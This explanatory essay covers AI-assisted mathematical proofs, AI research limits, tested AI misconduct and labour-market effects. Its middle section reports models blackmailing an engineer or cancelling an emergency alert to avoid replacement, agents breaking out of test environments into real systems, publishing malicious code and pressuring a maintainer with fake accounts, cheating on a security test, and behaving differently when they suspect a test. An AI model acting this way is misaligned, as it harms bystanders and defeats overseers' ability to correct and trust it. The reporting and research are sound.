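The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. It matters because it would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for counting them is off by at most about 1.1 million.

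Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his statement, which is unusually specific about who did what. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a real setting where they might also work. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

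Alpöge gives one example for experts, a suggestion from Claude that he expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The argument needed a substitute for a property that whole numbers lack, and a construction called a theta lift could supply a little of it each time. Claude proposed chaining theta lifts, with the number of lifts growing as the square root of the length of the sum under study. A sum of a million terms would need about a thousand lifts.

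Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because a brilliant mathematician guided the process for months. As some evidence for this, a research version of Claude failed to settle the hypothesis when asked to earlier in the year, although Anthropic reports that the attempt unexpectedly raised the share of the zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the AI seemed to have supplied one.

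That was not a controlled comparison. Claude may have improved between the two attempts, and it had new results to build on. The timeline in Alpöge's statement starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) says he can't tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in working with AI and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power. Nobody tested the same model and budget with a mediocre mathematician, or with no mathematician at all, so we don't know how much worse the results would have been in either case.

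Computers did almost all the line-by-line checking of the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The remaining danger was that the lines might prove something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. Experts had already vetted a short formal statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that the proof ended in exactly that statement. Several independently written programs then checked the reasoning. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

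Claude was used to check its own proof, but confidence in the result comes from conventional software that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. Dozens of people also compiled the same code. People's essential contribution was to state correctly what they wanted proved.

### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest network that connects a set of points, such as towns to be linked by cable. Computer scientists have known for a century how to find one, and since the 1990s they have had a method that uses random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. For decades, no one knew whether a method without random choices could be as fast.

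Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method on 23 November 2026. According to their account, quoted in Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the method.

This work was soon useful to others. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited it before the end of the month. According to the citing paper's acknowledgement, two of OpenAI's models helped with some of the proofs and with "drafting and exposition", so AI now shares the work of explaining results too.

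### A proof that nobody had understood

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns problems that require satisfying many constraints at once, such as drawing up a timetable. Roughly, the conjecture is that even a poor approximate solution to some of these problems is extremely hard to find. Many other results in computer science depended on it.

OpenAI released a proof and hundreds of other results on 6 October 2026. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's paid services. For most of these results, people did little more than pose the problem and write the prompt before the AI produced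 a proof.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. They mix admiration with exasperation. She found a "completely new bizarre code" central to the proof and called it "some alien craziness". She said the paper mentioned earlier work without explaining why it applied, cited irrelevant sources and was "so horribly written that it’s impossible to read it without AI help". A computer had checked the proof in Lean, but apparently no human yet understood it or almost any of the other results.

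Other experts felt they were in a race. In September, people messaged Dor Minzer, a leading authority on the Unique Games conjecture at MIT, to warn him that OpenAI might have a proof and that he should publish anything he had. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists then rushed out a milestone result of their own. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) reports "a complicated mix of feelings" about an earlier OpenAI result on a problem that had taken up a couple of years of his doctorate. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), one mathematician warned that "if we don’t adapt, there’s just no more math in 50 years".

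The AI was not hostile to Minzer or Yuen, and it produced a result that researchers in the field had wanted for decades. But researchers compete to be first, and credit for a particular theorem is close to zero-sum, so an AI can benefit a whole science and still deprive individual scientists of credit they had spent years working for.

### Whether people understand more

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." If Thurston was right, a proof that nobody can follow is unfinished, even if it is correct.

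Knowing that a conjecture is true is still useful, because people then know which way to look. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and she can now search for it without worrying that the conjecture is false. Researchers had also proved that many problems are hard if the conjecture holds, and all of those results became unconditional.

People have also learned from machine proofs and gone beyond them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof greatly, and they have started to. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports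 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length. A shorter proof can still be very hard to understand, but people have a much better chance of reading it.

AI can also help people read proofs. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of what one part of the proof achieved, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which put one together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

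The main worry is that people will have less incentive to make sense of theorems AI has already proved. Bessis says he announced what he considers his best theorem in an informal remark on the last slide of a talk, without a written proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but by claiming the result he had removed the reward for doing so. AI companies now publish theorems by the hundred, and whoever spends a year making sense of one can't be the first to prove it. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results, which may help.

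Bad writing is also a problem outside OpenAI's papers. In August Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude, announcing that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" as to be a problem for readers. So a machine's proof can add to human understanding, but so far that has depended on people or other AI systems doing further work.

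### Where AI research falls short

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", but much research has no such test.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, which includes analysing data centres and writing reports about AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most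 important findings.

These are weaknesses in choosing and explaining, the jobs people are supposed to keep. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a company couldn't fix the problem by having them grade themselves. But Epoch tested only a small number of tasks from one organisation, and its graders knew what they wanted from a report better than any outsider could. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

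Idrissi (2026), an associate professor in Paris, describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* the same need for supervision in mathematics that nobody has put into Lean. He gives any promising argument from one model to two or three others and asks them to find errors in it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat agreement between models as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. The doctor described by Amin and colleagues made the mistake Idrissi avoids, treating an AI's reading of the same X-ray as an independent second opinion.

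AI may also affect which questions people ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied was 4.63 percent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

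This is probably because AI works best where data is already plentiful, so researchers who use it crowd into the same well-studied areas. That would benefit each of them but harm science as a whole. The study can't prove this, since ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The effect on topics is also small, and most of the papers predate agents that can do research themselves. If those agents do best on questions with a definite answer, as the mathematical results suggest, they could draw people towards such questions or free them to work on others.

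### Successes are a selected sample

People hear about the problems AI solves but seldom about its failed attempts. Aaronson counted 372 results in OpenAI's October release. If the model had tried 1,000 problems, its success rate would be 37 percent, and if it had tried 10,000, under 4 percent. Either would be an extraordinary achievement, but they would imply very different things about how much help the model would need on the next problem. OpenAI has published figures on how many problems the model attempted, which most announcements omit.

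The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Yudkowsky points out that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had named this one for decades as the sign to watch for. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution around 2035.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a central conjecture in algebraic complexity, which says that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to calculate than the similar-looking determinant. This independent repetition is also reassuring, because two companies would be unlikely to succeed on the same day if success depended on one gifted person steering one model. However, the second company may have hurried its proof out when the first appeared.

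Selection bias also affects accounts of human guidance. Alpöge's guidance is well known because the proof worked. Mathematicians who confidently guide an AI in the wrong direction don't publish statements about it, so famous cases can't show how often human guidance does harm.

### Moving up or disappearing

These cases may show that people are moving from solving problems to choosing them, and to checking and explaining the answers. Another interpretation is that these roles are temporary and people will eventually have no part in the work.

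The speed of the change favours the more pessimistic reading. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI could "help you get unstuck" but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison 2025). In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) said that no single result was a world-beating breakthrough. Six months later, a single prompt was often enough for a major theorem, and the spanning-tree paper described its authors' role as tidying up.

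Checking is also moving from people to machines in mathematics. Experts can take months or years to confirm a new proof, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes using AI to translate proofs into a form that a computer can check much faster. People keep this job for longer in other fields, and two researchers spent a month checking the AES attack. But as the AI improves, they have fewer mistakes to catch, as with the clinical decisions.

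Explaining discoveries is probably less secure as a human role than it looks. Today's machine-written proofs are hard to read, but nobody has shown that they will stay that way. Companies have had far more reason to train models to find proofs than to write them up well. Claude volunteered to write a paper on its result about the Riemann zeros and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

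Choosing problems is different because it depends partly on what people want. Epoch's results suggest that AI isn't yet better than people at predicting which conjectures will lead somewhere interesting, but it may be soon. Even then, if people would rather have a treatment for malaria than a proof about six-dimensional spheres, a more capable AI couldn't correct that preference as it could correct an error in a proof. Moshkovitz imagines a mathematical world that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas", with AI checking those ideas and carrying them out. People could keep the role of choosing problems by right, even after machines became better at it, as long as those who own the machines and pay for the research still consult them.

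## How AI systems have behaved in tests and in use

The models that attacked HAWK and proved theorems belong to the same families as the agents that companies now give access to email, files and other computers. Researchers have watched such agents in many staged situations, and a few agents have broken into real systems during tests. These observations are the most direct evidence about whether existing AI turns against people, though they cover only systems that people can still switch off.

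### Facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by giving it a job at a fictional company, with access to staff email. The emails showed that the model was going to be replaced and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The test left the model few options besides accepting replacement or threatening to expose the affair. In most runs it blackmailed the engineer.

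Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 percent for the leading models.

In a more extreme version, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled the alert when the executive planned to replace them and had goals that conflicted with theirs. According to the legal research group LawAI, DeepSeek-R1 did so 94 percent of the time, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

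The models' written reasoning often resembles Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. One model, instructed to serve American interests, reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown because it couldn't serve those interests afterwards.

Anthropic acknowledged that its blackmail experiment had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". A real assistant could usually object, ask someone else or do nothing. Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a tester who traced the self-preservation to a single line in the instructions, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. That weakens the claim that the models wanted to survive regardless of their instructions. But as the tester pointed out, people write careless instructions in real life too. The experiment shows that these models would blackmail someone in some circumstances, but not how often such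 circumstances arise.

### Training against blackmail

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. A longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The zeros for these two models are therefore not very informative, though the scores of later models, which did not train on those scenarios, are more so.

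Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a temptation similar to those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the values behind the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI faced no temptation and only advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass a particular test, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited number of situations. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had misbehaved in a situation its tests had missed.

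### Break-ins during security tests

To measure how well a model can hack, AI companies hide a piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The company later found a fourth. In each case, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

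The models in the first three cases reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then it concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.
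- An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually went on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. It revised that judgement in September. Its researchers had edited the record of the Mythos 5 case to make it clearer that the internet was real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the break-ins to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

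The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had problems with Mythos 5 in July, when it tested the model with internet access deliberately left on and without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

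In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

The rate was 21 percent in AISI's test (nine of 43 runs) and about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search (six of 141,006 runs). The rates differ partly because AISI gave an unusually reckless model an open connection every time. Neither rate is a good estimate for ordinary use, where few people ask a model to hack anything and the safeguards are on. The companies may still face serious consequences. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of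 both companies.

### Newer models

Later Claude models have done better on related tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had weakened the barriers around the environment for that test.

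Alignment doesn't automatically improve with each new model. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The comparison between AI training and natural selection fails in this case, because OpenAI examined what its training had produced and rejected it. But such checks protect people only from faults that the tests can find.

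### Why the models misbehaved

The break-ins look most like cases of models pursuing their task literally. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. AISI describes a similar case in which a setup mistake made a security test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

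These models were adversarial, but they did harm more as a side effect of pursuing a goal than out of resentment like that of Čapek's robots. Most of the people they harmed or put at risk were strangers. The companies running the tests wanted the models to capture the flag, but not by harming or endangering people.

Another possible cause is that training rewarded the wrong conduct. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and a model may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Anthropic concluded that this mostly hadn't caused the blackmail, because experimental models behaved better as their reward-based safety training went on. The company blames its earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and did little to prepare a model to act on its own.

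Anthropic found no single cause for the break-ins. Biased reasoning appeared in the training records but didn't become more common as training progressed, which counts against the simplest version of the reward explanation. The company is still removing training tasks that reward misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating.

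The blackmail may also have been a kind of role-play. A language model first learns to continue text, and emails about an AI facing shutdown and an engineer having an affair resemble the opening of a thriller. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the emails as fiction and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Role-play can't be the only cause, though, because the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

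The Next Web (2026) objects that blackmail harms the victim just as much whether or not the AI is playing a part. That is true, but the remedy depends on why the AI did it. If a model is following a familiar script, its developers may be able to teach it a better one. If it has acquired a lasting goal of its own, learning how a good AI talks might only help it hide that goal.

### Stories in the training text

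If models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, then changing that text should change how they behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading models have.

One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus computer-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the text and showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. These documents ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction.

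The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. The added documents covered situations like some of these scenarios but not others.

| Training text | Bad choices in situations the added documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
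|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that hostile stories make models hostile is fairly weak. A model choosing at random between two options would score 50 percent, so 51 percent is little sign of hostility, and the added documents had no effect in situations they didn't cover. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the version trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing text about AI did help, but the filter removed factual writing along with fiction, so the result doesn't show that the fiction caused the bad choices.

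Good examples had a much larger effect, which also persisted after the further training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. The experiment has important limits because the researchers trained each version only once, and answering a multiple-choice question isn't the same as acting with access to someone's email.

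Anthropic's experiments bring the idea closer to real use. Kutasov and colleagues trained larger models, whose sizes the company hasn't disclosed, on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the researchers hadn't written them to address blackmail. They don't know which features of the stories matter. Stories like Banks's Culture novels may therefore slightly influence how advanced AI turns out.

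### When a model suspects a test

The opposite worry about contrived tests is that models behave well in them because they recognise them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that this suspicion had influenced a decision, and found them in 43 percent of its test records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how much suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

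Suppose a model takes 100 tests. It suspects it is being tested in 96 of them and behaves perfectly in those, but it misbehaves in three of the four it thinks are real. Its measured rate of misconduct would be 3 percent, although it misbehaves 75 percent of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time regardless of what it believes would get the same score.

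A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. The models that broke into real systems often justified their actions by reasoning that everything was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

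Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behavior in a test seriously even when the model reasons that nothing in the test is real. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated can harm them. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

### The same incentive, different conduct

The models in the blackmail test all had the same incentive to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 nearly always blackmailed, and Claude models a year later never did. So an incentive to resist people isn't enough to make a capable model do it, and training can determine whether it does. This is good evidence against the claim that conflict is necessary, at least for systems of this strength. Misconduct also doesn't simply increase with ability. Mythos 5.2 is newer and more capable than Mythos 5 but crossed its boundaries less than a tenth as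 often.

The same results give some support to the claim that conflict is likely by default. Several companies trained their models separately, without preparing them for this kind of situation, and all the leading models had high blackmail rates. The power-seeking theorem does not account for training, but in these tests ordinary training produced harmful behavior until developers worked to prevent it.

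The break-ins are a rare example of how models behave when they have real opportunities. The Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run with an open internet connection, and they kept looking for the flag. None tried to copy itself elsewhere. Mythos 5 did try to get money to pay for something that would help with the task. This was instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it stopped when the exercise ended because the model no longer had a goal to pursue. A system working on a project for years would have more uses for money and access, and more reason to keep them.

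A stronger system might also be able to hide misconduct that is visible in the records of today's models. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of the break-ins, that it doesn't know whether its training methods will work on much more capable models, and that its audits can't rule out catastrophic action by Claude.

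## Work, income and political power when AI does what it is told

Even if developers fixed all of these faults and every AI did exactly what its owner asked, many people could still suffer, because an owner may ask for things that take away other people's income or their say in how they are governed. Most people could also end up much better off. Economists have a fairly simple model of how the same technology can lead to either outcome.

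### Tasks, not jobs

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This has a displacement effect, because employers no longer need people for those tasks. It also has a productivity effect, because production gets cheaper, customers buy more, and employers want more people for the remaining tasks. New technology can also create tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

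Suppose a town has 100 people who translate contracts. Each translation takes three hours to draft and one hour to check, so a translator finishes two in an eight-hour day. At $100 per contract, they earn $200 a day.

Then an AI starts drafting the translations for $10 each, and the translators only check them. Each translator now checks eight contracts a day. The price falls to $50 a contract, so customers want 800 contracts a day, up from 200, which is just enough to keep all 100 translators busy. Each translator brings in $400 a day, or $320 after the $80 cost of the AI. Employers need another checker to produce more, so they compete for checkers and push their pay up towards $320.

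Later the AI learns to check translations too, for $5 each. No employer will then pay a person more than $5 per check, or $40 for a day of eight checks.

| | Price of a contract | A translator's daily pay |
|---|---|---|
| People draft and check | $100 | $200 |
| AI drafts, people check | $50 | up to $320 |
| AI drafts and checks | about $15 | at most $40 |

The first step made the AI an economic complement to the translators, and the second made it a substitute. Customers gained from both steps. A translator's $40 would buy more translated contracts than $200 used to, but it wouldn't cover the same rent.

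The translators gained from the first step only because customers wanted many more contracts. If customers had wanted 400 at the lower price, there would have been work for only 50 translators, and competition among all 100 would have driven pay down. Their share of the revenue fell from 100 to 80 percent even though their pay rose. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers labour's share of the value produced, whether wages rise or fall.

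Models of whole economies show a similar reversal. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise when AI complements labour and fall when it is a perfect substitute. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), however, wages eventually stagnate even when tasks complement one another, because the model's two effects cancel out. Economists also disagree about how much a human bottleneck would limit growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), slowly improving labour holds back growth in a model by Jones and Tonetti, while in one by Davidson and colleagues growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

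In the past, the displacement of workers by automation has sometimes outweighed the creation of new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow US employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of theirs, which found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered local wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points.

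### Support agents and programmers

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known field study of generative AI, found that an assistant that suggested replies during chats helped customer-support agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 agents at a company that gave them the assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little.

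The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it probably passed on good agents' habits to beginners. That helped the beginners but made the experienced agents' knowledge less scarce, and nobody had paid them separately for that knowledge.

This early result concerns a tool that predates ChatGPT, and customer support has since moved closer to the second step of the translation example. Anthropic (2026) reports that automated help with payments and billing is common in the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software. These businesses no longer need a human agent for every conversation, though they may have kept their agents for harder problems.

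METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The study randomly assigned whether its 16 programmers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The blogger Dubach recounts that the programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

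The result soon went out of date, and METR found it hard to replace. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, 57 programmers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial and by 4 percent for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away.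 Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

Neither study can show what happens to wages. A programmer who works faster may earn more, or an employer may need fewer programmers. Economists have to look at employment records to find out.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed records come from ADP, which handles payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

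The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in its sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in November 2022). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

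The employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI came mostly from employers hiring fewer of them. Young workers in these occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than others, and base pay changed little. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to it. In occupations where people mostly worked with it, employment was flat or rising, and the gains were clearest for workers over 40. The task model predicts this pattern if AI can replace what beginners learned from textbooks but still depends on the judgement of experienced workers.

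The study doesn't prove that AI is responsible, and its own checks give reasons for doubt. In a sample of firms tracked since 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees halves the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which isn't clearly different from zero. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

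Adjusting for education accounts for other things that may have hurt graduates, but if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. A general slowdown in hiring could also be a cause, since it hurts people looking for their first job more than those who already have one. But it explains less well why the young lost ground mainly where people delegate to AI.

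According to TechInformed, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Fortune (2026) reported in July McCrory's view that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market as a whole, with unemployment at 4.2 percent. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who would have become a programmer but takes a job in a shop has lost something without raising the unemployment rate.

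### Delegating to AI and working with it

Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automation when people delegate a task and as augmentation when they work on it with the model. It measures only how people interact with Claude and does not check whether they do better than they would alone. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat product. PPC Land reports that the augmentation share of chats had risen from 52 to 53 percent by February 2026.

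The share of automation in the business traffic meanwhile fell sharply, perhaps more because of how the software divides up work than because people delegated less. Programmers had moved much of their work from the chat product to Claude Code, an agent that breaks a job into many small requests, and each request counts separately. The drop is therefore probably not a sign of more collaboration.

A later comparison avoids this by looking at whole sessions. Anthropic (2026) had a model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's other products, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of work. For example, a typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single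 human instruction.

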